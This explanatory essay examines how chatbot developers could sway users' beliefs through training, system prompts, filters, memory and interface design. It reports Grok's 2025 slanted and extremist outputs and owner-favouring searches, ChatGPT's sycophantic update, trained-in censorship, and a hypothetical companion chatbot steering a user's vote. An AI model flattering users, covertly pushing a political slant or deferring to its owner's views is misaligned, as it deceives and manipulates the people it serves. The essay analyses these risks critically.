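# How chatbot developers can influence what users believe, and the risks for democracy

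## How could the maker of a chatbot influence what users believe?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn the patterns of language from enormous quantities of text. The chatbot's developer is the company that trains the model and writes its standing instructions. The developer's decisions largely determine how the chatbot handles a disputed question, which facts it puts first, and whether its tone is impersonal or friendly.

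Those decisions reach a very large number of people. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. The count comes from OpenAI itself, and it may include people with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that well over a billion people worldwide were using standalone AI tools each month in late 2025.

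The best figures on how people use chatbots come from the United States, where Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. It found that 49% of adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in a 2024 survey with slightly different wording, and 24% used one every day. Searching for information was the most common purpose (42% of all adults), while only 13% got news from chatbots and 4% used them for companionship. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults and Gemini 24%, while no other chatbot exceeded 17%, so a few companies hold most of whatever influence chatbots have.

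### The worry as a chain of four claims

The fear that developers could sway public opinion through their chatbots combines several claims, and it is easier to judge with the claims laid out separately:

1. Developers control what a chatbot says and how it says it.
2. A human-like manner earns users' trust.
3. Conversation with a trusted chatbot changes what people believe.
4. The same change, repeated across millions of users, distorts democratic opinion.

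Each step from a developer's choices to an effect on democracy needs its own kind of evidence. To find out how much control developers have, researchers can compare a model's answers before and after a change in its training or instructions. To test whether a human-like manner increases trust, they can give two groups of people the same information from chatbots that differ only in tone or appearance. They can measure belief change by comparing the opinions of people who have discussed a topic with a chatbot with those of people who talked about something else. The claim about democracy is the hardest to test because researchers cannot rerun an election under different conditions. It depends partly on how many people's opinions shift and how long the shift lasts, and partly on a view of how citizens ought to form their opinions.

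The argument depends most on the claim that conversations with a chatbot can change people's opinions. If they couldn't, the other steps would hardly matter. The argument depends less on friendliness, because a chatbot might persuade users who feel no warmth towards it, either with good arguments or with false but plausible facts. Evidence that friendliness has no effect would therefore not refute the claim that chatbots change beliefs. People may also trust a friendly chatbot on some subjects but not others, for example by following its recipes but ignoring what it says about immigration.

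### How a chatbot differs from a newspaper, a search page or a feed

Newspaper owners, search companies and social media platforms all influenced public opinion before chatbots existed, but their influence had limits. A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, so rivals and angry readers can publicly criticize what it printed. A search engine has real power through how it ranks results, but it traditionally leaves users to choose among sources that disagree. A social media feed is personalized and its ranking is obscure, but its posts come from many authors.

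A chatbot selects information and writes it into a single answer. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue that the conversational format may lead people to mistake a statistical prediction for a definitive answer or for advice. The reply also gives few clues about how complete it is, whereas a search page at least shows the reader that there are other results.

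Conversations with a chatbot happen in private, so a slanted answer leaves no public page for critics to examine. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) notes that a chatbot can fit its message to a single listener, whereas a celebrity endorsing a product has to address everybody at once. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also respond to an objection when the user raises one.

These differences are a matter of degree, and they are shrinking as search engines become more like chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, so the one-answer format reaches people who never open a chatbot. Unlike newspaper readers, chatbot users can also ask for the opposing case or a source and get it in seconds, though that doesn't mean many of them do.

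### How the worry developed

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is a catalogue of 21 risks, written mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind. It notes that one party to a conversation can influence what the other thinks "without the other person necessarily noticing". People do this in ordinary ways, by raising some themes before others, framing a debate or steering the conversation. The passage is mainly about privacy, since a chatbot might use these techniques to draw out personal information. The catalogue covers political messaging elsewhere, as something malicious outsiders might automate. It classes all of these risks as "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet established how likely they were in practice.

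Burtell and Woodside described a hypothetical case in which a person watches a televised debate between two candidates and then messages a chatbot that plays the part of a romantic partner. The chatbot asks what the person thought of the debate and steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate's competence, using points chosen for that person. Burtell and Woodside did not measure how well this would work, but they did show that people already had relationships with companion chatbots. Their example was Xiaoice, which Microsoft first developed in Asia. It averaged 23 conversational turns per session by its makers' count, compared with nine for text conversations between people.

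In a milder scenario from the same paper, the companion recommends a restaurant that paid for the mention. ChatGPT has since begun to carry advertising, which brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Selling advertising gives a developer advertisers as well as users to serve, though it can be done without altering the chatbot's answers.

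In 2024 the discussion widened to assistants that act on a user's behalf and remember their preferences. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study written largely at Google, argued that the fluent language and personalisation that make assistants useful also leave people open to inappropriate influence. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, focused on the design choices that make a chatbot seem human. Maeda and Quan-Haase suspected that a friendly manner, one result of such choices, shifts a reader's attention from whether the answer is true to whether the chatbot seems trustworthy.

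These works mainly extrapolate from robots, voice assistants and simpler chatbots to systems that were only just arriving. That was sensible at the time, but it can't replace experiments on the newer systems themselves.

### Why people respond socially to a machine

Much of this reasoning rests on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this interpretation by the user from anthropomorphic design, in which a developer deliberately adds human-like cues. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists typical cues: a name, a voice, an avatar, emojis, the word "I", and phrases such as "I understand" or "I feel".

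Developers decide whether to give a chatbot a name or a typing icon, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, but they do not choose every cue that makes it seem human. A model may write about feelings and experiences because the people who wrote its training text did.

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an influential explanation for why such cues work on people who know better, and Akbulut and colleagues adopt it. People know far more about human beings than about anything else, so when something unfamiliar behaves in a vaguely human way, they first draw on what they know about humans. The wish to understand and predict what is going on strengthens this habit, as does the wish for company. In an experiment by Eyssel and Reich, people whom the researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw a robot as more human-like.

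ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, followed simple rules and often just turned a user's statement back as a question. Some users nevertheless attributed understanding and empathy to it, which researchers call the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people who use ELIZA quickly lose the impression that it is an agent, while people who use a modern language model do not. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance does not prove that the model has a mind, and might only strengthen the ELIZA effect.

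Systematic experiments followed in the 1990s under the slogan "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber found in 1994 that people applied politeness norms and gender stereotypes to computers, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. For instance, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one.

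Psychologists call it "mindless" anthropomorphism when a person responds socially to a machine without a considered belief that it is like a human, and "mindful" anthropomorphism when the person holds that belief. Weidinger and colleagues cite 2012 work by Kim and Sundar in which people found information more credible when it came from a more human-like chatbot. A notice that reads "you are talking to an AI" may not prevent mindless anthropomorphism, because it corrects a false belief that the mindless kind doesn't depend on.

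Gambino, Fox and Ratan, whose 2020 paper Akbulut and colleagues discuss, dispute the idea that people apply human social norms to every machine. They argue that how sociably people behave towards a technology depends on the cues it gives. If so, developers have more influence than they would if every computer set off the same reflex, because they can choose the cues a chatbot gives.

It is less clear how much human-like cues affect users. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which pooled many experiments on text chatbots and found that these cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, a broad category that includes rapport, attitudes and behaviour as well as trust. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task, and other studies have found that human-like cues can unsettle people or annoy experienced users.

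### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is the attitude that a chatbot is competent or well-meaning. Maeda and Quan-Haase distinguish cognitive trust, which comes from a sense of competence, from affective trust, which is a feeling of safety and dependability. A warm manner seems more likely to increase affective trust. A user can feel at ease with a chatbot and still check its arithmetic.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a chatbot's advice. Some definitions of trust include reliance. Madsen and Gregor's definition, quoted by Maeda and Quan-Haase, covers both confidence in a system's recommendations and willingness to act on them. It is safer to treat trust and reliance separately, because what people say often differs from what they do. For example, a voter in a hurry may follow a chatbot's summary of a ballot measure and then tell a pollster that she does not trust AI.

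Persuasion is a change in belief, whether or not anyone intends it. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave out intention. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of this. Persuasion also does not require trust, since a good argument can convince someone who dislikes its source. If an experiment finds only that people rate a friendly chatbot as more trustworthy, it has not shown whether the chatbot changes their opinions.

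### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the difference in opinion between people exposed to an attempt at persuasion and a control group who were not. The control group is needed because the news, or just answering a questionnaire, can also change people's opinions.

Suppose 1,000 people join a study on free bus travel. Half are randomly assigned to a chatbot that argues for free buses, and the other half to one that talks about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates free bus travel from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). If the bus group averages 55 and the cooking group 50, the persuasive effect is 5 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot. Researchers often call these points "percentage points", which can be misread as meaning that 5% of people changed sides.

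The same result can also be given in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average member of the bus group would be at about the 58th percentile of the cooking group. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it also depends on how closely people already agree. On a question with a standard deviation of 20, the same 5-point shift would count as 0.25.

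Chance also affects who lands in which group, so the measured difference between the groups is uncertain. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of that uncertainty, runs from roughly 2 to 8 points.

The setting of a study also affects its results. In a survey experiment, paid participants do an assigned task, such as a chat, and then answer questions, so they consider arguments they might have skipped at home. A field experiment randomises people under conditions close to ordinary life. Researchers also have to question participants again some weeks later, because people who appear persuaded on the day can return to their earlier views. The effect on a whole country depends on how many people have the conversation and how long its effect lasts. If one voter in five had the bus conversation, and its effect lasted until polling day, the 5-point shift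 among those voters would come to 1 point across the electorate.

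## How do developers set what a chatbot says and how it sounds?

A developer shapes a chatbot at two stages. During training, it chooses the text the model learns from and the kinds of answer it rewards. Once people are using the chatbot, the developer can rewrite its standing instructions, choose which web pages it draws on, block some replies and redesign the interface. Marc Faddoul, director of the research organisation AI Forensics, described five such layers of influence in a March 2026 essay for the Taipei Times and called them the "algorithmic influence stack". He argued that the company, or somebody with power over it, could build their own interests into any of them. The table divides these layers further and gives rough times.

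| Lever | What it can change | Time to take effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which facts and arguments the model has to hand | Months | Very little |
| Example answers | Format, tone, refusals, treatment of disputed topics | Days to weeks | Only the resulting behaviour, as a rule |
| Preference training | Which of many possible answers the model favours | Days to weeks | Only the resulting behaviour, as a rule |
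| Character training | Lasting traits such as warmth or curiosity | Days to weeks | Sometimes the list of traits |
| System prompt | Tone, topics, which sources to distrust | Minutes | The text, if the developer publishes it or somebody extracts it |
| Web search | Which pages feed the answer | Minutes to days | The cited pages, but not those passed over |
| Filters | Whether a question or answer gets through | Minutes to days | A blocked reply, but not the rule behind it |
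| Memory | How an answer fits one particular user | From one chat to the next | Part of it, and only to that user |
| Interface | Name, voice, suggested next questions | Days | Nearly all of it, though users may get different versions |

### Setting a chatbot's habits in training

Training begins with a large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next word. The developer decides which sites to include, what to filter out and how much weight to give the rest. Changing a chatbot's answers this way is slow and imprecise. Deleting a few articles from a collection of trillions of words won't change what the chatbot says about immigration, though a developer can add a large new source. Faddoul gives the example of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025 as an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia. Faddoul writes that its purpose includes supplying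 training data for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI.

After this stage, a model continues a text instead of answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations written by people or other models. If the examples answer questions about abortion and gun control by setting out two sides, the model learns the pattern and applies it to topics the examples never mentioned. It also learns from the examples when to refuse and how often to apologise.

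Preference training comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same question, following the developer's written guidelines on what makes an answer good. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

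If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters are expected to choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much during this training. A developer can also skip this last round of training, have the chatbot draft several replies, and send the user the one with the highest score.

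This procedure can turn a mild preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the chatbot's answers. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points. In the standard version of the method, training carried to its ideal end point multiplies the odds of a warm answer by e^(lead ÷ penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave warm answers half the time would end up giving them 98% of the time. Real training stops short of that point but pushes in the same direction, and it does the same for any political phrasing that raters like.

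In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users had rewarded flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' rules, recounts that OpenAI later acknowledged that the feedback data had contributed to the problem.

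Character training uses the same method to give a model a personality. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, staff write down traits such as open-mindedness. The model then writes messages relevant to a trait, drafts several replies and ranks them by how well they fit it. These rankings replace the human comparisons, but staff check how the traits change the model's behaviour. A few sentences written by a handful of employees can therefore affect the tone of every conversation. Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, so a decision about tone may affect content too.

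### Changing a chatbot already in use

The system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It is the quickest way to change what a chatbot says about a subject. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explains that a new prompt can alter behaviour without fully updating the model. A prompt can also change tone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company used a system prompt in January 2026 to make the default personality of one ChatGPT model "more conversational", and users can adjust warmth and emoji use themselves in a menu.

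Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, so Faddoul goes too far in writing that the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all secret. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the writer Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in a 17,000-word Claude prompt. These were short passages that Anthropic seemed to have added to correct problems after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, which its training data was too old to include.

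Developers can also change a model's internal workings directly. In 2024 Anthropic located the internal features that Claude used to represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend $10, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This took far more work than editing a prompt, and the change was obvious to users because the model kept mentioning the bridge where it wasn't relevant. A smaller adjustment involving a less conspicuous idea would be harder to notice.

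When a chatbot searches the web, software picks a few pages and gives their text to the model. Whoever sets the rules for choosing those pages influences the answer without changing the model. Citations help users check which sources the chatbot used, but they don't show which sources were left out. Developers can also use input filters, which can stop a question before it reaches the model, and output filters, which can remove or alter the reply. Every large developer has good reasons to use these filters, such as blocking instructions for making a bomb, but a censor could use them just as effectively.

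Memory lets a chatbot carry facts from one conversation into the next. OpenAI (2025) gives a harmless example in the October 2025 edition of its behaviour rules. A user asks for the roster of "the giants", and the chatbot lists the baseball team because it has stored the fact that this user follows the San Francisco Giants. A stored fact about how the user votes could shape an answer about taxes in the same way, and an auditor who tests the chatbot from a new account would not see that answer.

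The interface affects which questions people ask. A suggested follow-up can turn a chat about rent towards rent control or towards immigration, and the user will feel that the choice was theirs. Some suggestions appear in the model's own replies. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted a ChatGPT model to cut "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of replies, such as "You'll never believe…".

Users also don't all get the same chatbot. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans and for those who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, so for a time how much ChatGPT flattered people depended partly on what they paid.

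### What developers say their chatbots should do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and rewrote it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to "exercise good judgment" when their instructions don't cover a situation.

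GPT should be objective about politics by default. It may take a side when a user asks it to, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It should not assume that a user wants a slanted answer just because it thinks the user would like to hear one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This second rule matters more now that the chatbot has memories it could use to guess what a user wants.

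The 2025 edition's rule against steering says the chatbot must not influence users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by hiding relevant facts or through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On a moral question such as euthanasia, it should normally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a position, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI also set "red lines" for itself, including that it would not let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rewrite left these red lines unchanged.

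But objectivity is only a default, and a deployer (a business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model) can turn it off. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a deployer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No" and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user "may not be aware" of the instruction, but allows it because it wants to give deployers wide latitude, within usage policies that forbid some kinds of deception. In another approved answer, a chatbot named Fred says it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4, because the deployer wants that kept secret.

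OpenAI holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. The promise is clear and covers the fastest way to change what a chatbot says. Outsiders would find it easier to check than a promise about training, because somebody may extract the text of a prompt, while a slant from training is spread through billions of numerical settings.

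OpenAI has changed its position on how warm its chatbot should sound more than once. An earlier edition of its Model Spec gave the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. By October 2025 the company had added limits. If a user mentioned feeling lonely, the chatbot could offer to listen, but it could not say that it wished it could hold them or that talking to them made it happy. It could answer "how are you?" naturally if people were unlikely to mistake it for a human. The 2026 rewrite dropped most of the detailed style rules and lets the style adapt to each person's preferences. Mowshowitz regrets that it also dropped passages on kindness and on loving humanity, which he does not regard as matters of style. Outsiders now have fewer written rules against which to check the chatbot's manner.

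Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and asks it not to volunteer political opinions, much as a professional dealing with the public would not. Claude may influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. In doubtful cases, the constitution's test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them. If not, it is probably manipulating them. On warmth, Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Here too, a deployer can change some defaults, for example by asking for one-sided arguments in a debate-practice app.

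These documents describe aims, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers against rules from such documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Both developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are better evidence that a gap exists between the documents and models' behaviour than of how large it is now.

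### Grok in 2025: orders, rogue edits and accidents

The fullest public record of a developer changing a chatbot's political answers concerns Grok, which replies to users in public on Musk's social network X. The record includes deliberate decisions by the company, edits it disowned, and behaviour that apparently nobody chose, and people reading Grok's replies can't easily tell these apart.

Grok 3 appeared in February 2025. Users soon reported that it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and Trump as the person in America who most deserved the death penalty. xAI announced that it had responded to the death penalty answer with a prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases. Users then found that Grok's search instructions now included an unannounced order to ignore any source that identified Musk or Trump as a spreader of misinformation, according to The Decoder's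 *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed the change. He wrote that an employee had made it "because they thought it would help" and that the company had reversed it once users complained. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that reviewers had missed the edit. He also cited the prompt's visibility as proof of xAI's openness, although the prompt included an instruction that Grok never display it.

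By mid-April Grok no longer named the two men. It answered that the biggest source of misinformation was hard to identify, and gave the same answer when The Decoder rephrased the question. The site took this consistency as a sign that the change was intentional. That is a reasonable guess, but ordinary retraining or a change in search results could have had the same effect, and nobody outside xAI could check.

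On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. People who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary or the renaming of HBO Max got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The remarks stopped within hours. After more than a day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy.

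xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares similar claims about the treatment of white people there, as Platformer noted. Faddoul observes that the company's supposed bugs all seem to agree with Musk's views. The pattern is suggestive, but it can't show who gave an order, since an employee hoping to please Musk might make the same edit unasked. Either way, one person was able to rewrite the political instructions of a widely read chatbot in the middle of the night.

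In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Around 6 July xAI changed the prompt, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. This time nobody called the edit unauthorised. Grok then told a user who asked about electing more Democrats that it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

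Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. It blamed a separate update that had restored old instructions for Grok's X account for about 16 hours. These told Grok to reply like a human, be engaging and reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. If that account is right, instructions about style did as much harm here as instructions about politics. xAI had chosen to make Grok provocative, but it is unlikely to have wanted this result.

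Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Others saw the same behavior with questions about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked which mango is best. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

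Willison's explanation was that the model had information about which company built it and who owned that company, and inferred that it should use the owner's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI gave a similar explanation. The wording of the question also mattered. When users asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok consulted a range of sources and sometimes drew up a table of arguments. On 15 July xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A chatbot can therefore favour its owner's politics without anybody asking it to, and people found out in this case largely because Grok displayed its searches.

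### Testing Grok with its old prompts

The New York Times measured how changes to the system prompt had affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, using xAI's interface for programmers. They repeated the questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives several of the results.

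When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under its May prompt. Under the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". xAI then instructed it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and by 11 July it called that idea of gender "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

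By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the article excerpt on FlowingData. An instruction to distrust the media and speak bluntly evidently doesn't move all of a chatbot's answers towards one party's positions. A developer that wanted a particular answer on abortion would have to ask for it more directly, and others could recognise a more direct instruction more easily if the prompt became public.

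The reporters also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have the editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, about as ChatGPT and Gemini did. This is good evidence that the public Grok's slant came mainly from its prompt and not from its training. But the test didn't fully reflect how Grok is used on X, where people don't ask it survey questions and its replies also depend on the surrounding posts. It also didn't measure whether the answers changed readers' minds.

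One change to Grok's answers can be traced to Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The public radio station WUSF (2025) reported that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern Musk often raises. In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk, and told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke such answers.

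### Pressure from governments

Governments can also influence what a chatbot says, and in China the state sets many of the limits. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that would undermine state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

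Faddoul writes that the filters of Chinese chatbots censor all references to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. When the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, users saw it begin answers on sensitive subjects and then delete them, as a chatbot with an output filter would. Copies of the model that people ran on their own computers, without the app, still avoided some of the same subjects. DeepSeek had evidently trained part of the censorship into the model itself, so anyone who downloads the model gets that part too. OpenAI's rules give refusing to discuss the same massacre as an example of a violation, on the grounds that avoiding a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda".

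The United States has used its purchasing power instead. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, behaviour rules or test results.

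The order is far milder than the Chinese rules. It covers only what the government buys, not consumer chatbots, and it lets a company keep a slant that it discloses. Apart from the preamble, its neutrality principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already promise. But the order names only one ideology as a threat to neutrality, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and the administration that wrote it also awards the contracts. A developer that wants those contracts has a reason to adjust its chatbot's answers in one direction. The developer probably wouldn't train a separate model for federal customers, so ordinary users would get the adjusted answers too.

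Developers could make such an adjustment in the guidelines for raters, which outsiders rarely examine. Faddoul reports that after Trump's second inauguration Apple revised its AI training instructions to avoid labelling the president's supporters "radical" or "extreme". Apple has denied that its policy changed. The instructions became public only because journalists obtained them, and a user of the finished product could not have told that anyone had rewritten them.

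## Do people trust and believe a chatbot more when it seems human?

A developer can make a chatbot friendlier by adding a few lines to its system prompt. If friendliness earns trust, and trust makes people believe what they read, those lines give the developer some power over users' opinions. Experiments provide modest evidence that friendliness earns trust, and weaker evidence that trust leads to belief. In one closely controlled experiment, a friendly tone made a chatbot less persuasive.

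### How much human-like cues add to trust

Klein's 2025 meta-analysis gives the broadest estimate. It combined 142 papers with 41,642 participants and found that human-like cues had an average effect of g = 0.36, which means 0.36 standard deviations after a correction for small samples. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, that would be a rise of just under half a point. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the more human-like chatbot would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

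The average of 0.36 covers every kind of social response. Finding a chatbot charming counts as much as following its advice, so 0.36 is not an estimate of the effect on trust.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) measured trust separately. In the first part, carried out at Google Research, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot grasped their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%), all of which developers can adjust.

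The researchers then made four versions of the chatbot and randomly assigned them to 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One change gave the chatbot a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds. Another made it more sociable, so that it showed empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted its manner to the user. Some people got both changes, some got only one, and some got a plain chatbot with a robot emoji. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

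Together the changes raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. To measure trust, the researchers had participants play a trust game with real stakes, in which they decided how many of 100 points to hand over to the chatbot. Participants handed over almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plain one. The test was sensitive enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, and the data were 12 to 35 times as likely if the cues had no effect as if they had one. This is good evidence that the cues had a tiny effect on trust or none, at least during a few minutes of small talk.

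Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest a reason. The cues made the chatbot seem warmer and more human but not more competent or intelligent, and people may need to see competence before they hand over anything of value.

The results differed between countries. Brazilians who used the human-like versions said they trusted the AI more and were more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants said they trusted it less when it had the human-like appearance and delivery without the added sociability. There is only thin evidence for the paper's conclusion that the risk of human-like design depends on culture. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The study compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant by chance if the cues had no effect. According to the paper's summary,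 the cues made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the increase from the full set of cues was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

People might respond differently when they have money at risk. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use versions of a financial adviser chatbot designed to seem more or less human. Those who found the adviser more human-like had more trust in its competence and more emotional trust in it, and that trust led them to see less risk in following its advice. But among participants who knew a lot about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like saw more risk in its advice.

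Reani and colleagues based their analysis on how human the adviser seemed to each person, rather than on which version the person saw, because two people can look at the same screen and experience it differently. This means that random assignment no longer rules out other explanations for the result. For example, someone who likes chatbots in general may rate the adviser as both human-like and trustworthy, with neither opinion causing the other. The study therefore links seeming human with being trusted, but it can't establish how much trust a developer would gain by adding a name and a face.

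### Trust that grows with use

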